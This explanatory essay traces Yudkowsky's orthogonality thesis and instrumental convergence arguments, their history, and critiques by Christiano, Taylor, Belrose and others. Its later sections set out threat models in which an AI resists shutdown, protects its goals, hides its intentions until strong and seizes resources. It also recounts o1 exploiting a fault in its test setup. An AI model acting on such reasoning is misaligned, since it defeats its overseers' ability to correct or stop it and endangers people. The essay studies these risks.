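# Eliezer Yudkowsky on orthogonality and instrumental convergence

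## What are the two arguments, and where did Yudkowsky's versions come from?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. His best-known claim is that a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all thinking and planning, would very probably kill everyone unless its builders first learned how to give it the right goals.

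Two more general claims support that one. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that the best plans for most final goals share certain steps, such as acquiring resources. A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake (Yudkowsky often writes "terminal" goal). An instrumental goal is one it pursues only because it helps achieve a final goal. If someone studies for an exam to become a nurse, and wants to be a nurse to look after sick people, then looking after sick people is the final goal, and passing the exam and becoming a nurse are instrumental goals.

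The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. If the orthogonality thesis is true, such a machine could have any level of intelligence. If instrumental convergence is true, much of its behaviour would still look familiar. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article for his explanatory website Arbital, Yudkowsky points out that it could do scientific research without any curiosity, because knowledge would help it make paperclips later, and could pretend to be nice for as long as that was useful. The goal is deliberately silly, so nobody is tempted to think it is secretly worthwhile, and the machine needs no malice to pursue it.

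Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, not about which minds anyone will want to build or which goals are good. It contradicts views that a mind's intelligence determines its goal. One such view is that every AI will end up caring only about its own survival. Another is that an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, see that it was stupid and come to value all sapient life instead. Yudkowsky held something close to the second view as a young man.

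### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In November 1996 Yudkowsky (1996), then seventeen, wrote to a mailing list of transhumanists (people who hope to outgrow human limits through technology) to announce a web page with an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. Over the next three years he built an argument for that instruction with two main parts.

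One part was a convergence premise, which appears in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky 1999), a web page he updated in 2000. Yudkowsky argued there that with a superintelligence, one could achieve almost any ultimate goal better, faster, or for more people. His examples included joy, truth, God, freedom and law. He concluded that even a person who has no idea what life is for has a reason to build a superintelligence. This is recognisably instrumental convergence, used as a reason to build one quickly.

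The other part was that the superintelligence would be moral on its own. That December, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote to the philosopher Nick Bostrom that if something is truly and objectively the moral thing to do, then the entities that exist after the Singularity will be bound by the same reasoning. Bostrom replied that he was not at all certain, since some very intelligent humans are also very wicked and he did not see why passing some threshold of intelligence should make wickedness impossible.

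Yudkowsky had what he considered a formal reply to the possibility that there is no objective morality to discover. Let *p* be the probability that at least one goal has a value other than zero. If one does, suppose that option A is worth *a* and option B is worth *b*; if none does, both are worth nothing. The expected values are then *pa* and *pb*, so for any *p* above zero, however small, A beats B exactly when *a* is greater than *b*. The possibility that life is meaningless therefore does not affect the decision. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) gave that possibility a "moderate probability" and declined to worry about it for this reason.

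In February 1999 Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to machines. He told Bostrom that an AI that starts with no goals can act as if some goal G has value (Yudkowsky 1999). It will also have general rules of thumb, for example that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it. So "think about G" gets a positive value, and the machine has something to do. He claimed that a reasoning system would then generate further goals whatever goals it had started with. Bostrom replied "What?!?" and proposed, as a hedge, giving the machines respect for human rights as a fundamental value, since they could always revise it if they found an objective morality that required them to. Yudkowsky said he could live with that, but worried that built-in goals would drive an AI insane when they clashed with the goals it had worked out for itself.

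The next day Yudkowsky went further, writing that superintelligences probably have no goal systems and that goals are "entirely unnecessary". Bostrom (1999) answered that this was impossible by definition, because to act intelligently is to act with a purpose, and a purpose is a goal. A cold but shrewd military commander can do without emotions, he argued, but even he must know what outcome he is trying to bring about. Bostrom also held that people do not deliberately change their most fundamental values, because they could judge the change only by those same values. Yudkowsky told him he was simply wrong. He said that people do it every time they change religion, and that his own fundamental values had moved from "eat and sleep and survive" through serving humanity and bringing about a Singularity to "do what is right".

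This last exchange is the most surprising one to read now. Bostrom was defending something close to reflective stability, the property of an agent that would choose to keep its goals even if it could change them. Yudkowsky argued against him, but later used reflective stability as one of his own arguments for orthogonality. He did not concede in these messages, and they do not show that Bostrom was the person who eventually persuaded him.

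At the time, this view led Yudkowsky to want AI built quickly. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999) named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race and AI as the way to get past that danger. He wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. The Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, was founded in July 2000 to pursue that sort of project. Even then, he saw some danger from AI. He told Bostrom that he did not mean to let selfish, badly programmed machines of less than human intelligence destroy humanity, but he trusted the really intelligent ones.

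In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky explains his error through a character he calls "Eliezer1997". When critics warned that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity, Eliezer1997 took them to be saying either that this was the right thing to do or that nothing was right, in which case there was no reason to hold back. Yudkowsky identifies two mistakes in this reasoning. First, he had thought of utility as a substance, so he took "meaningless" to mean that every outcome had zero utility and that this case dropped out of the calculation. But the case would also drop out if every outcome were worth exactly 100, because only differences between outcomes affect a choice. Second, he had thought of "should" as a pure force of compulsion that would bind any mind able to derive it. He had assumed, without noticing, that an argument which compels every possible mind is the same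 thing as what human beings mean by "right". In a companion essay, *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he calls that equation "unconsidered and unjustified".

The second mistake seems to me the one that did the damage.

The arithmetic is sound for an agent that already cares about whatever turns out to be valuable, but other agents have no reason to carry it out. The argument also doesn't specify G, so every step still holds if G is "cover the world in paperclips". Without the moral premise, the convergence premise remains, but it now supports the opposite conclusion. If more intelligence and more resources are useful for almost any goal, they are also useful for goals that no human shares.

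Yudkowsky warns that he does not trust his memory of these old ideas, and says that rereading his early work is too painful. The messages of 1998 and 1999 support his recollection on the main point. They also include the claim, which he leaves out of the essay, that a superintelligence would have no goals in the ordinary sense.

Yudkowsky changed his mind soon after. In January 2002 he told a correspondent that the meaning-of-life page was "a bit obsolete" in light of a newer work, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. It covers the design features that a benevolent AI would need, so by then he regarded benevolence as something that engineers have to put in. He has since asked readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. This history counts against the complaint that orthogonality is too obvious to be worth stating, since its best-known defender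 spent years denying it, but it isn't evidence that the thesis is true.

### The order of publication

Yudkowsky's first widely read statement of the new view was a chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", which he circulated in draft in 2006 and published in 2008. The chapter doesn't use the present name of either thesis, but it does contain his line about an AI that neither hates nor loves you and has a use for your atoms. Much of the chapter warns against picturing an AI as a kind of person. One passage describes old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky suggests that the artist took attractiveness for a property of the woman herself and never asked what a giant insect would find attractive.

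Also in 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published "The Basic AI Drives", on tendencies he expected in all advanced AI systems. Bostrom (2012) named the two arguments "the orthogonality thesis" and "the instrumental convergence thesis" in *The Superintelligent Will*, which presented them together and quoted the bug-eyed monster example. Yudkowsky's compact version followed in 2013, in MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*. His longer Arbital articles came later and are now available on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

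Yudkowsky also gave a very short version in 2016, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in a blog post. Yudkowsky had asked which of his premises Caplan denied. The first was that "intelligence can be directed toward any compact goal", that AIs are not automatically nice, and that moral internalism is false (Caplan 2016). Caplan accepted that AIs are not automatically nice, found the rest too full of jargon to judge, and assumed that it all meant roughly the same thing. But the claims are not quite equivalent. Moral internalism, in the form Yudkowsky rejects, is the view that anyone who understands what is right must be moved by it. A person could reject that view and still expect most AIs to turn out nice for some other reason.

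### Three versions compared

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. The axes are at right angles (hence "orthogonal"), and every point is a possible agent. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He qualifies the claim with "more or less" to allow for exceptions. For example, a very dim system might lack the memory to hold a complicated set of motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a note that a logically possible combination may not be easy to build.

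The 2013 wording is similar. MIRI described the space of possible minds as so large that nearly every set of preferences belongs to some agent in it, and that agent may also have great computing power and be skilled at getting what it prefers. Both versions are claims that certain minds are possible. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky calls this the weak form and adds a strong form, in which the agent need be no more complicated, twisted or inefficient than its goal requires. To illustrate the strong form, he supposes that aliens offer you vast wealth for every paperclip. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan to make them at least as well as you could with that incentive.

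Someone who accepts only the weak form could grant that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and still hope that it would be an anomaly, limited by whatever kept it from noticing how pointless its goal was. The strong form rules that out. It also rules out the view that a mind can have an odd goal but has special trouble keeping it, which is a milder version of what Yudkowsky believed in 1999. He writes that if such trouble turned up for every goal except kindness to sapient beings, that would count against orthogonality. Bostrom remarks that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values, but he does not make this part of his thesis.

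The three men disagree less about the substance of the convergence argument than about what sort of thing converges. Omohundro defines his drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom calls Omohundro's papers pioneering and says the underlying idea is the same as his own, but he dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might sometimes resist. He notes that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, though most people with goals of any kind have good reason to do it. His own thesis is that some "instrumental values" raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

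Yudkowsky's 2013 version uses the language of utility functions. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so an agent can be described as seeking the highest expected number. He holds that most utility functions generate some of the same instrumental goals, because filling a galaxy with either happy beings or paperclips takes matter and energy. His later article moves furthest from Omohundro's language of "drives" and treats convergence as a property of the best plans. A paperclip maximizer doesn't have to value science for its own sake to do research. It only has to understand, at least as well as we do, that some kinds of research lead to more paperclips.

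| | Omohundro | Bostrom | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and final goals | No thesis by this name; writes about all advanced AI systems | More or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal, in principle | Weak form: such a mind is possible. Strong form: it need be no more complicated or less capable than its goal requires |
| What converges | "Drives", meaning tendencies | Instrumental values | Steps in the best plans for most final goals |
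| Room for exceptions | Designers can explicitly counteract a drive | Holds for a wide range of goals and situations, and for many agents | Holds for most goals; an agent can have a final goal of not doing a particular thing |

The exceptions in the last row differ in what they imply a designer could do. Omohundro's definition suggests that a designer could find the drive and add something to oppose it. If Yudkowsky is right, there is no separate drive to oppose, so a designer who wants the AI to leave people alone has to change its goals or how it searches for plans. The 2013 text explicitly allows for this, noting that an AI that really did love you would not want to break you up for spare atoms.

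Yudkowsky mostly credits others for the two arguments. MIRI's list of theses refers readers to Bostrom's paper and a 2013 paper by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong for orthogonality, and to Omohundro and Bostrom for convergence. It cites Yudkowsky's own writings only under the other three theses, on self-improving AI and on the complexity and fragility of human values. These citations are suggestions for further reading and do not settle who had which idea first. The 2006 draft of Yudkowsky's chapter predates Omohundro's paper, and Bostrom had already doubted that intelligence brings morality with it in his 1998 reply to Yudkowsky.

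## Can a mind of any intelligence have any goal?

Yudkowsky answers this question with a weaker and a stronger claim, and critics of one often get a defence of the other in reply.

The weak form is that a highly intelligent mind with almost any goal is possible. The strong form adds that such a mind need not be more complicated or less capable than its goal requires, or have odd defects in how it thinks about itself. Yudkowsky also gives a general version. Let *U* be any function that scores outcomes. An agent that steers towards high *U* scores faces no difficulty in its thinking beyond that of working out which policies would lead to them.

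Yudkowsky tests this by imagining aliens who offer a galaxy's worth of resources for each paperclip. People who took the offer would need to know how many paperclips a given plan would produce and how to find a plan that produces many. Both are questions of fact, hard only in the way that engineering and politics are hard. People would still harvest food and eat it, because they couldn't make many paperclips while starving. The answers don't depend on the payment, so an agent that simply carries out whichever plan produces the most paperclips can do the same calculation without being paid.

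The test shows that planning gets no harder when the motive changes, but the people in the story have a full set of human interests, so it doesn't show that a mind that wanted only paperclips would be good at planning. Yudkowsky uses instrumental convergence to address this. If you can see that a machine without curiosity would end up with fewer paperclips by ignoring electromagnetism, a machine at least as clever as you can see it too.

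The claim has several limits. Some goals are too hard for anyone to plan for, even if paid. Yudkowsky's example is making a cryptographic hash (a scrambled digital fingerprint) of the quantum state of the universe come out as zero as often as possible. Other goals are contradictory, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. He also excludes goals that specify why the agent pursues them, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. The thesis requires only one suitable agent for each goal, so a given design may not be able to accept every goal. AIXI-tl, a theoretical design for a general learning agent, can care only about things it computes from its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and it would be hard to rebuild it to care about large diamonds in the outside world. The thesis is also not a prediction about what developers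 will build.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2015) asked how much worse a paperclip maximizer could be at thinking before the strong form counted as false. His comment, *I am pretty surprised by how confident the voters are*, appeared under Yudkowsky's article, where readers had been giving the thesis a probability of 99%. Yudkowsky proposed that the maximizer should be about 95% as efficient at thinking as any other agent with the same resources, and about equal in technology. Christiano had assumed that the gap must shrink towards nothing as agents become more sophisticated. He thought 99% was too confident even if the standard were 50% efficiency, though he would then accept "very likely".

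In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, Christiano suggested that orthogonality could fail if a powerful mind contains many internal processes, some of which work to spread themselves. Controlling them would take constant effort, and an agent that wanted only to expand might need less of it. He did not think a small loss would matter much. In his toy model, two projects compete and their productivity typically varies by a factor of two, so a project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time. He also expected that a failure of orthogonality would be more likely to rule out human values than the goal of making paperclips, so he wrote that "most plausible failures of orthogonality are bad news".

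### Four arguments for the thesis

The oldest argument is based on the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 of them, a number more than 300,000 digits long. A claim that at least one mind has a given property therefore has that many chances to be true. Human beings, who all share brain structures such as the cerebral cortex and cerebellum, are a tiny fraction of these possible minds.

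But the argument works equally well for any property. Anton Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonality*, compared it to claiming that some integer has two different prime factorisations because "there are so many integers". He also gave the example of an agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A huge space of minds seems to contain powerful agents like that too, yet defenders of orthogonality usually deny that any exist. Yudkowsky replied that the argument "doesn't finish the story" but does counter the habit of asking what AIs want, as if they were a newly discovered tribe. He concedes in his own article that, to a sceptic, it supports at most an "ultraweak" version, in which the mind exists but may be feeble or very hard to specify. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* adds that superintelligent minds might have strongly correlated motives,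 as human minds do, even if no law requires it.

The next argument comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who noticed that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Yudkowsky needs only part of this, the idea that we can answer questions of fact without answering questions of value. We can find out whether it is sunny without deciding whether it is better to be outdoors. In the same way, a machine can find out which actions lead to more paperclips without deciding what is good. It then ranks actions by how many paperclips they lead to, where a person might rank them by how good they are.

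One version of this argument is no better than the argument from numbers. In this version, some mechanism in the mind produces each value judgement, so a different mechanism would produce a different one. That is true, but some mechanism also produces the judgement that 2 + 2 = 4, and nobody concludes that a brilliant engineer could believe the answer is 5. The better version is that changing what an agent does with its predictions leaves them as accurate as before, whereas a false belief about arithmetic would make the engineer's predictions less accurate. Yudkowsky acknowledges that an efficient thinker must still rank what matters to decide which experiments to run and which questions deserve its time. He again relies on instrumental convergence, since a paperclip maximizer can rank questions by how much the answers would help it make paperclips.

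Yudkowsky uses the idea of reflective stability to address the worry that a clever enough mind would examine an odd goal and drop it. He imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he foresees that he would then murder people, which is bad by his present values. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer that could rewrite itself to promote the welfare of all sapient life would refuse, because the rewritten version would make fewer paperclips. Bostrom told Yudkowsky something similar in 1999.

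Yudkowsky argues that this reasoning protects goals but not beliefs. Someone who thinks the sky is green might refuse to be changed into someone who thinks it is blue, because the new belief would seem false. But an agent with beliefs about the sky also has a reason to look up, since it knows that it would see different things in different worlds. Wanting paperclips gives an agent no similar reason to check a sensor and want something else. Geraschenko's objection is harder to dismiss. He wrote under Yudkowsky's article that the pill story shows an agent trying to keep its preferences, but not that it can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. An agent that kept circular preferences might stay weak because of them.

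The last argument is that researchers can write down formulas for idealised agents that pursue whatever utility function someone supplies. No claim about what all minds must want can be true of these agents. The simplest formulas describe agents that cannot modify themselves and that need more computing power than their whole environment contains. Later work on "tiling agents", which can build successors that share their goals, removed the restriction on self-modification. By early 2017 this work covered agents that reason about themselves and are uncertain about mathematics, but their computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If the time were exactly 2^(2^*n*) steps for a statement of size *n*, a statement of size 10 would need a number of steps 309 digits long.

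Yudkowsky thinks this shifts the burden of proof. Anyone who believes that every AI will come to value sapient life must hold that these designs can become practical for that goal but never for paperclips, and no research suggests such a difference. Christiano called the point about unbounded agents the "only robust argument in favor" and said that it "doesn't speak to efficiency". This seems fair, because the idealised designs make a good case for the weak form, but the strong form also depends on extrapolating from them to machines that someone could run. The pill story and instrumental convergence make that extrapolation more plausible by removing two specific reasons to expect an odd goal to be a handicap. Neither the argument from numbers nor the cruder reading of Hume supports the strong form.

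### Would a mind that understood morality follow it?

Moral realists hold that moral truths exist regardless of what anyone thinks, and some of them expect a superintelligence to find these truths and act on them. Their case often starts from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He seems irrational, even though he has no false beliefs and knows that Tuesday is just a calendar label and that the pain will be his. These realists argue that if becoming more rational would rid him of this indifference, it might also rid a machine of its interest in paperclips.

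The example can also be used against the realist, because the man is consistent, weighs evidence properly and foresees exactly what Tuesday will be like. If he is irrational, it is because he fails to respond to a good reason, and the ability to respond to reasons may be separate from the skill at prediction and planning that the thesis is about. The realist needs a further argument that one brings the other.

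Yudkowsky denies that the paperclip maximizer is making a moral mistake. It takes someone apart for their atoms because it correctly believes that doing so will produce more paperclips, not because it disagrees with anyone about the value of human life. It might predict very accurately what people would say about right and wrong, but when it rewrites its own code, it considers how many paperclips the new code will yield and never whether the code is justified. He says its behaviour is therefore no evidence against objective morality, since the machine never tries to work out what is right. The orthogonality thesis therefore rules out only the view that moral knowledge motivates every mind that has it. It is compatible with the milder view, more common among philosophers, that people who call something right are claiming, among other things, that it motivates them.

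Some philosophers define intelligence so that an agent with absurd ends does not count as intelligent. Yudkowsky accepts this use of the word, but argues that a machine able to build Dyson spheres (shells of solar collectors around a star) would be just as powerful if we called it unintelligent. A substantive objection would have to name a practical task that the machine would do worse because it ignored moral truth.

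This answers the attempt to settle the question by definition, but it assumes that a capable mind can keep its moral understanding separate from its choices. The idealised agents do so by construction, but minds that learn to reason in general might not, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued. The machine in the story masters human moral philosophy to deceive people, yet never uses it to question its own goal. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial.

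### Do goals survive a change of concepts?

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, rejects the strong form. Taylor's "obliqueness thesis" is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values but does not lead all agents to the same values, moral or otherwise. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay that builds on this view, rejects the idea that a mind has one part for beliefs, which updates with intelligence, and a separate part for values, which does not.

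Taylor's clearest argument is that a goal depends on some account of what the world contains, because it has to refer to things in the world. People wanted food and friends long before anyone knew about atoms. They now have to fit those wants into physics, and the old categories do not map neatly onto the new ones. The concept of a paperclip belongs to a human-scale picture of the world. A mind that thought in terms of quantum fields would have to decide what counts as a paperclip, and its original goal might not determine the answer.

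Another argument starts from the formula for expected utility, in which an agent weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. Only the product of the two affects its choices. Suppose you think rain is as likely as sun, and an umbrella is worth 4 to you in rain and −3 in sun. You expect to gain 0.5 by carrying it, so you do. Someone who gives rain a two-in-three chance but values the umbrella at only 2 in rain expects to gain 1/3, and carries one too. In general, doubling the relative probability of some worlds and halving the utilities there leaves every choice the same. Behaviour alone therefore cannot separate an agent's beliefs from its values. Since nobody thinks that beliefs are independent of intelligence, Taylor doubts that values are. The payment test relies on the same fact, because it replaces a strange desire with a strange belief about aliens.

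But the umbrella example is weak evidence about how minds are built, because observers may be unable to separate an agent's beliefs from its values even when its designers wrote them into separate parts of the program. The argument about concepts is a stronger objection. Still, Yudkowsky accepts a difficulty as evidence against orthogonality only if it affects every goal except kindness, and translating "paperclip" into new physics looks no harder than translating "happiness", and may well be easier. In a LessWrong discussion of the 2026 essay, one commenter suggested imagining that you tried in good faith to go on making diamonds as you became more intelligent. You would sometimes have to revise your idea of a diamond, but you could still do something recognisably like making them.

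So the weak form still holds, but the strong form needs a qualification. An agent can keep pursuing a goal as its concepts improve, but what it pursues may drift, and no one knows how far. Taylor's very rough guess is that intelligence and values are only 3 degrees apart, where 90 would be full orthogonality, but Taylor adds that it is unclear what question it is an answer to. A reader replied that 60 seemed closer.

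### Competition and training

The April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* adopts Taylor's view and, following the philosopher Nick Land, argues that goals drift towards valuing intelligence for its own sake because competition favours agents that do so. It accepts that intelligence does not bring human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible. But it denies that we should expect a machine able to improve itself to keep a thin goal that training happened to give it. To keep that goal, the machine would have to continually translate "paperclip" into its changing picture of the world, resist every change to itself that would make its motives more adaptive, and hold off rivals that do none of this.

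The obvious reply is instrumental convergence, since a paperclip maximizer can pursue intelligence "for now" as a means to making paperclips, just as agents with other goals would. The essay answers that this explains how an agent can act curious without having curiosity as a final goal, but not whether the agent's motives would survive long competition. It cites humans as evidence, since evolution shaped us to reproduce, yet we invented birth control and built the Large Hadron Collider.

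Some commenters on LessWrong said that none of this bears on orthogonality. They read even the strong form as a claim about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch, and they accepted that some goals are more likely than others to emerge from competition. Others answered that the essay accepts the weak form and disputes only the strong one, which says that the agent need not be inefficient. Both sides have a point. If the extra work of translation makes a paperclip maximizer think less well, that is evidence against the strong form. But if it loses only because it uses resources to make paperclips while its rivals use theirs to grow, its goal puts it at a disadvantage without impairing its thinking.

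The case for the competitive advantage is itself shaky. One commenter pointed to ants, which are very successful without being clever, and suggested that swarms of simple, fast-changing agents might beat very intelligent ones. The essay also argues that it is contradictory for a machine to be reflective enough to defeat everyone yet never notice that its goal was an accident of training. Another commenter replied that the machine would notice and not care. People who know that their values are accidents of evolution mostly keep them. And if a single system won early, the competition might end before it changed anyone's goals. The essay calls this "the real crux", though it predicts that even a lone winner would need more and more intelligence to stay in control. It lists observations that would count against its argument, such as more capable models keeping their exact training targets even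 when their understanding of the world changes greatly.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, objects to the orthogonality thesis on the basis of how developers build AI systems now. *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* quotes her as calling the thesis "trivial, false or meaningless/confused", and disputes that it is trivial by pointing out that the young Yudkowsky did not believe it. Modern systems acquire their abilities by learning from large collections of examples. She argues that the knowledge and skills they learn favour some goals over others, and that some goals are much harder to instil because suitable examples are scarce. She thinks Yudkowsky overlooks this because he still pictures intelligence as a general engine that works separately from whatever it has learned.

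Yudkowsky wrote in a tweet that if a superintelligence can calculate how to fill a galaxy with paperclips, "you can just as easily have a superintelligence which does that thing". But a developer who must train the machine on examples may find one of these superintelligences easier to get than the other.

*Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that someone can construct an AI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that a single AI can switch between arbitrary goals as it operates. A system that has learned skills suited to one goal may be bad at switching. But a reply to *Orthogonality is expensive* points out that Yudkowsky's thesis requires only that agents with different goals can exist, not that they be identical apart from a small slot labelled "goals". Two agents with the same computing power and different goals may well end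 up with different knowledge, one of them knowing far more about metallurgy.

Belrose's objection therefore doesn't affect the weak form. It counts against the strong form only if the scarcity of data reflects something about minds in general, but the scarcity may reflect only how people currently train them. Yudkowsky had already written that the thesis isn't meant to hold for "every way of constructing agents", and he concedes in notes for an unfinished part of his article that some goals might be much harder to build and test than others. These qualifications protect the thesis, but they also mean that we can infer very little from it about any particular AI that comes out of training.

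## Would most goals lead an AI to take resources and remove threats?

In Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, Yudkowsky describes landing on a distant planet and finding giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. You would guess that someone had built them, even if you couldn't tell whether the builders were making cars or computers. Efficient ways of moving energy are useful for so many purposes that you can recognise the work of a planner without knowing the planner's goal.

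His semi-formal definition treats every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long in a simple programming language as a utility function. He discards those that are too slow to run, or so irregular that no realistic amount of computing could find good plans for them. He then divides all possible plans into a class X, such as plans that acquire more resources, and the rest. X is convergent if, for at least 90% of the remaining utility functions, the best plan an agent could find is in X.

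For a single agent, the condition is that argmax E[*U* | plan] lies in X, meaning that the available plan with the highest expected utility belongs to X. The utility function *U* need not mention X. A chess program usually protects its pawns because that helps it win, and it gives one up when a sacrifice would win faster. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer wouldn't tear down a working paperclip factory just to have more metal.

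The 90% figure is a judgement, and nobody has done the count. Yudkowsky calls the threshold arbitrary, and his test is whether it "sure looks like" the best plans fall in X. The answer might also depend on the programming language and on how much weight long programs get, since about half of all strings of up to 1,000 bits are exactly 1,000 bits long.

### Resources

Making paperclips or diamonds takes matter and energy. An AI with the seemingly more modest goal of keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible could also use them, to build a fortress around the button and store energy for repairs. Using up one more star might raise the chance that the button stays pressed from 99.9% to 99.99%.

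Yudkowsky says an agent will want every joule of energy it can get if, for every plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. The improvement can be tiny, as long as it never disappears. Goals of producing as many of something as possible, or of making an outcome as probable as possible, tend to meet this condition, but a goal that can be completely satisfied by a plan that uses little energy does not.

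To call a class of plans X convergent, we need to believe that for most goals, no plan outside X does better. Showing that X would help isn't enough. Paying Yudkowsky $20,000 for a plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but so would paying someone else $400. It is easier to believe that no outside plan does better when X is a broad class like "acquire resources" than when it is a narrow one like "mine resources with pickaxes".

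Even a narrow plan can set a minimum for what we expect an AI to achieve. Yudkowsky supposes that an unopposed paperclip maximizer could make 10^55 paperclips by converting all the matter it could reach. We should then expect it to make at least that many, whatever plan it follows, and anyone who predicts restraint has to explain how restraint would yield more. If people or other machines could stop the AI, it would have to allow for the chance that expansion fails, and its best plan may be different.

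### Threats

The same reasoning applies to threats. Suppose an AI expects to make 10^55 paperclips if it runs undisturbed and almost none if its operators switch it off. A 1% chance of shutdown then lowers its expected output by 10^53 paperclips, so it would devote a great deal of resources to removing that chance. Operators who might rewrite its goal also threaten its expected output, as does a rival AI that would use the same matter for something else. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* lists avoiding shutdown, protecting one's goals and preventing competitors among its plausible examples.

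The same reasoning can lead an AI to hide its intentions. Open resistance with a 2% chance of failing and getting the AI shut down would be worse than living with the 1% risk. A weak AI with a bad goal might therefore do best by seeming friendly until it was strong enough to win. This makes the theory harder to test, because it predicts good behaviour from some dangerous systems.

Southan, Ward and Semler dispute one item on the list, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Even if they are right, a paperclip maximizer would still refuse a new goal, as Gandhi refuses the pill. Their argument weakens the claim that every rational agent must protect its goals more than it weakens the prediction that agents like the paperclip maximizer would protect theirs.

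Yudkowsky allows for exceptions. If you treasure a particular oak tree, you won't cut it down for wood, however many other goals would favour doing so. He also expects an AI to take only what it needs if its utility function penalises affecting the world and its task can be finished with limited effort in a limited region. But he thinks few utility functions have both features, so engineers would have to add them deliberately, and a failed attempt would leave the default in place. Patching one behaviour at a time may not work either, because an AI that has to keep its own off-switch might build a successor without one.

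### Would an easygoing AI last?

In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues against relying on an AI to be content with limited resources, as many people are when they stop working once they have enough money. His quickest argument is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

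He also argues that tenacity comes with ability. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about pawns, but it defends every pawn because it searches for positions that lead to a win. Someone could make a version that gives pawns away when it is sure of winning, but it would be no simpler to build.

His other example is o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI tested in 2024 by asking it to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string. A bug had stopped the target program from starting. The model searched the test setup, found another fault and used it to start a new copy of the target that output the string. Yudkowsky thinks o1 persisted because OpenAI had reinforced chains of reasoning that reached correct answers, which taught the model to notice errors, back up and try another route.

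These examples are good evidence that capable systems will work around obstacles, but weaker evidence that they will try to take all the energy they can. The task given to o1 had a definite end, and Stockfish plays chess without trying to acquire more computers.

Yudkowsky tries to close that gap with an argument about satisficers. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility passes some threshold. He points out that building a maximizer would also pass the threshold, just as a very lazy person might find it easiest to create hardworking genies. So a satisficer might not remain one. But many other plans would pass too, and the threshold gives the agent no reason to prefer this one. Whether it builds a maximizer depends on how it searches for plans.

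Another argument in the same essay seems stronger. Training might give an AI a messy utility function with a hundred parts, and the one-more-joule condition would hold if just one of them kept rewarding extra energy. This assumes that the other parts do not penalise expansion enough to cancel the gain.

### What the formal models prove

MIRI researchers Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to express the resource argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, a workshop paper for the AI conference AAAI. They describe a universe made of separate regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and its resources determine which actions are available. It always finds the strategy that maximizes its utility, which is the sum of its scores for the regions' final states.

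Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in region *h*. The paper proves that if harvesting *h* yields at least as many resources as it uses, and the resources gained let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy harvests *h*. An agent that cares a little about *h* still harvests it whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in *h*.

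In their toy example, each region is a row of 0s and 1s, and the agent wants 1s in the regions it cares about. It can burn a digit to get a unit of energy or use a unit to flip a digit. If it is indifferent to a region *h* and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns all the digits in *h* or all but one. If it cares about *h*, it leaves at most one 0 there and turns the rest into 1s or burns them. Either way, anyone living in *h* who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would lose it.

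Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems are not mathematically difficult and that the agent in their model is more or less omniscient. The agent is also outside its universe, so the model represents its survival only crudely. The paper shows what follows when taking resources helps an agent achieve its goal, but not how many goals this is true of.

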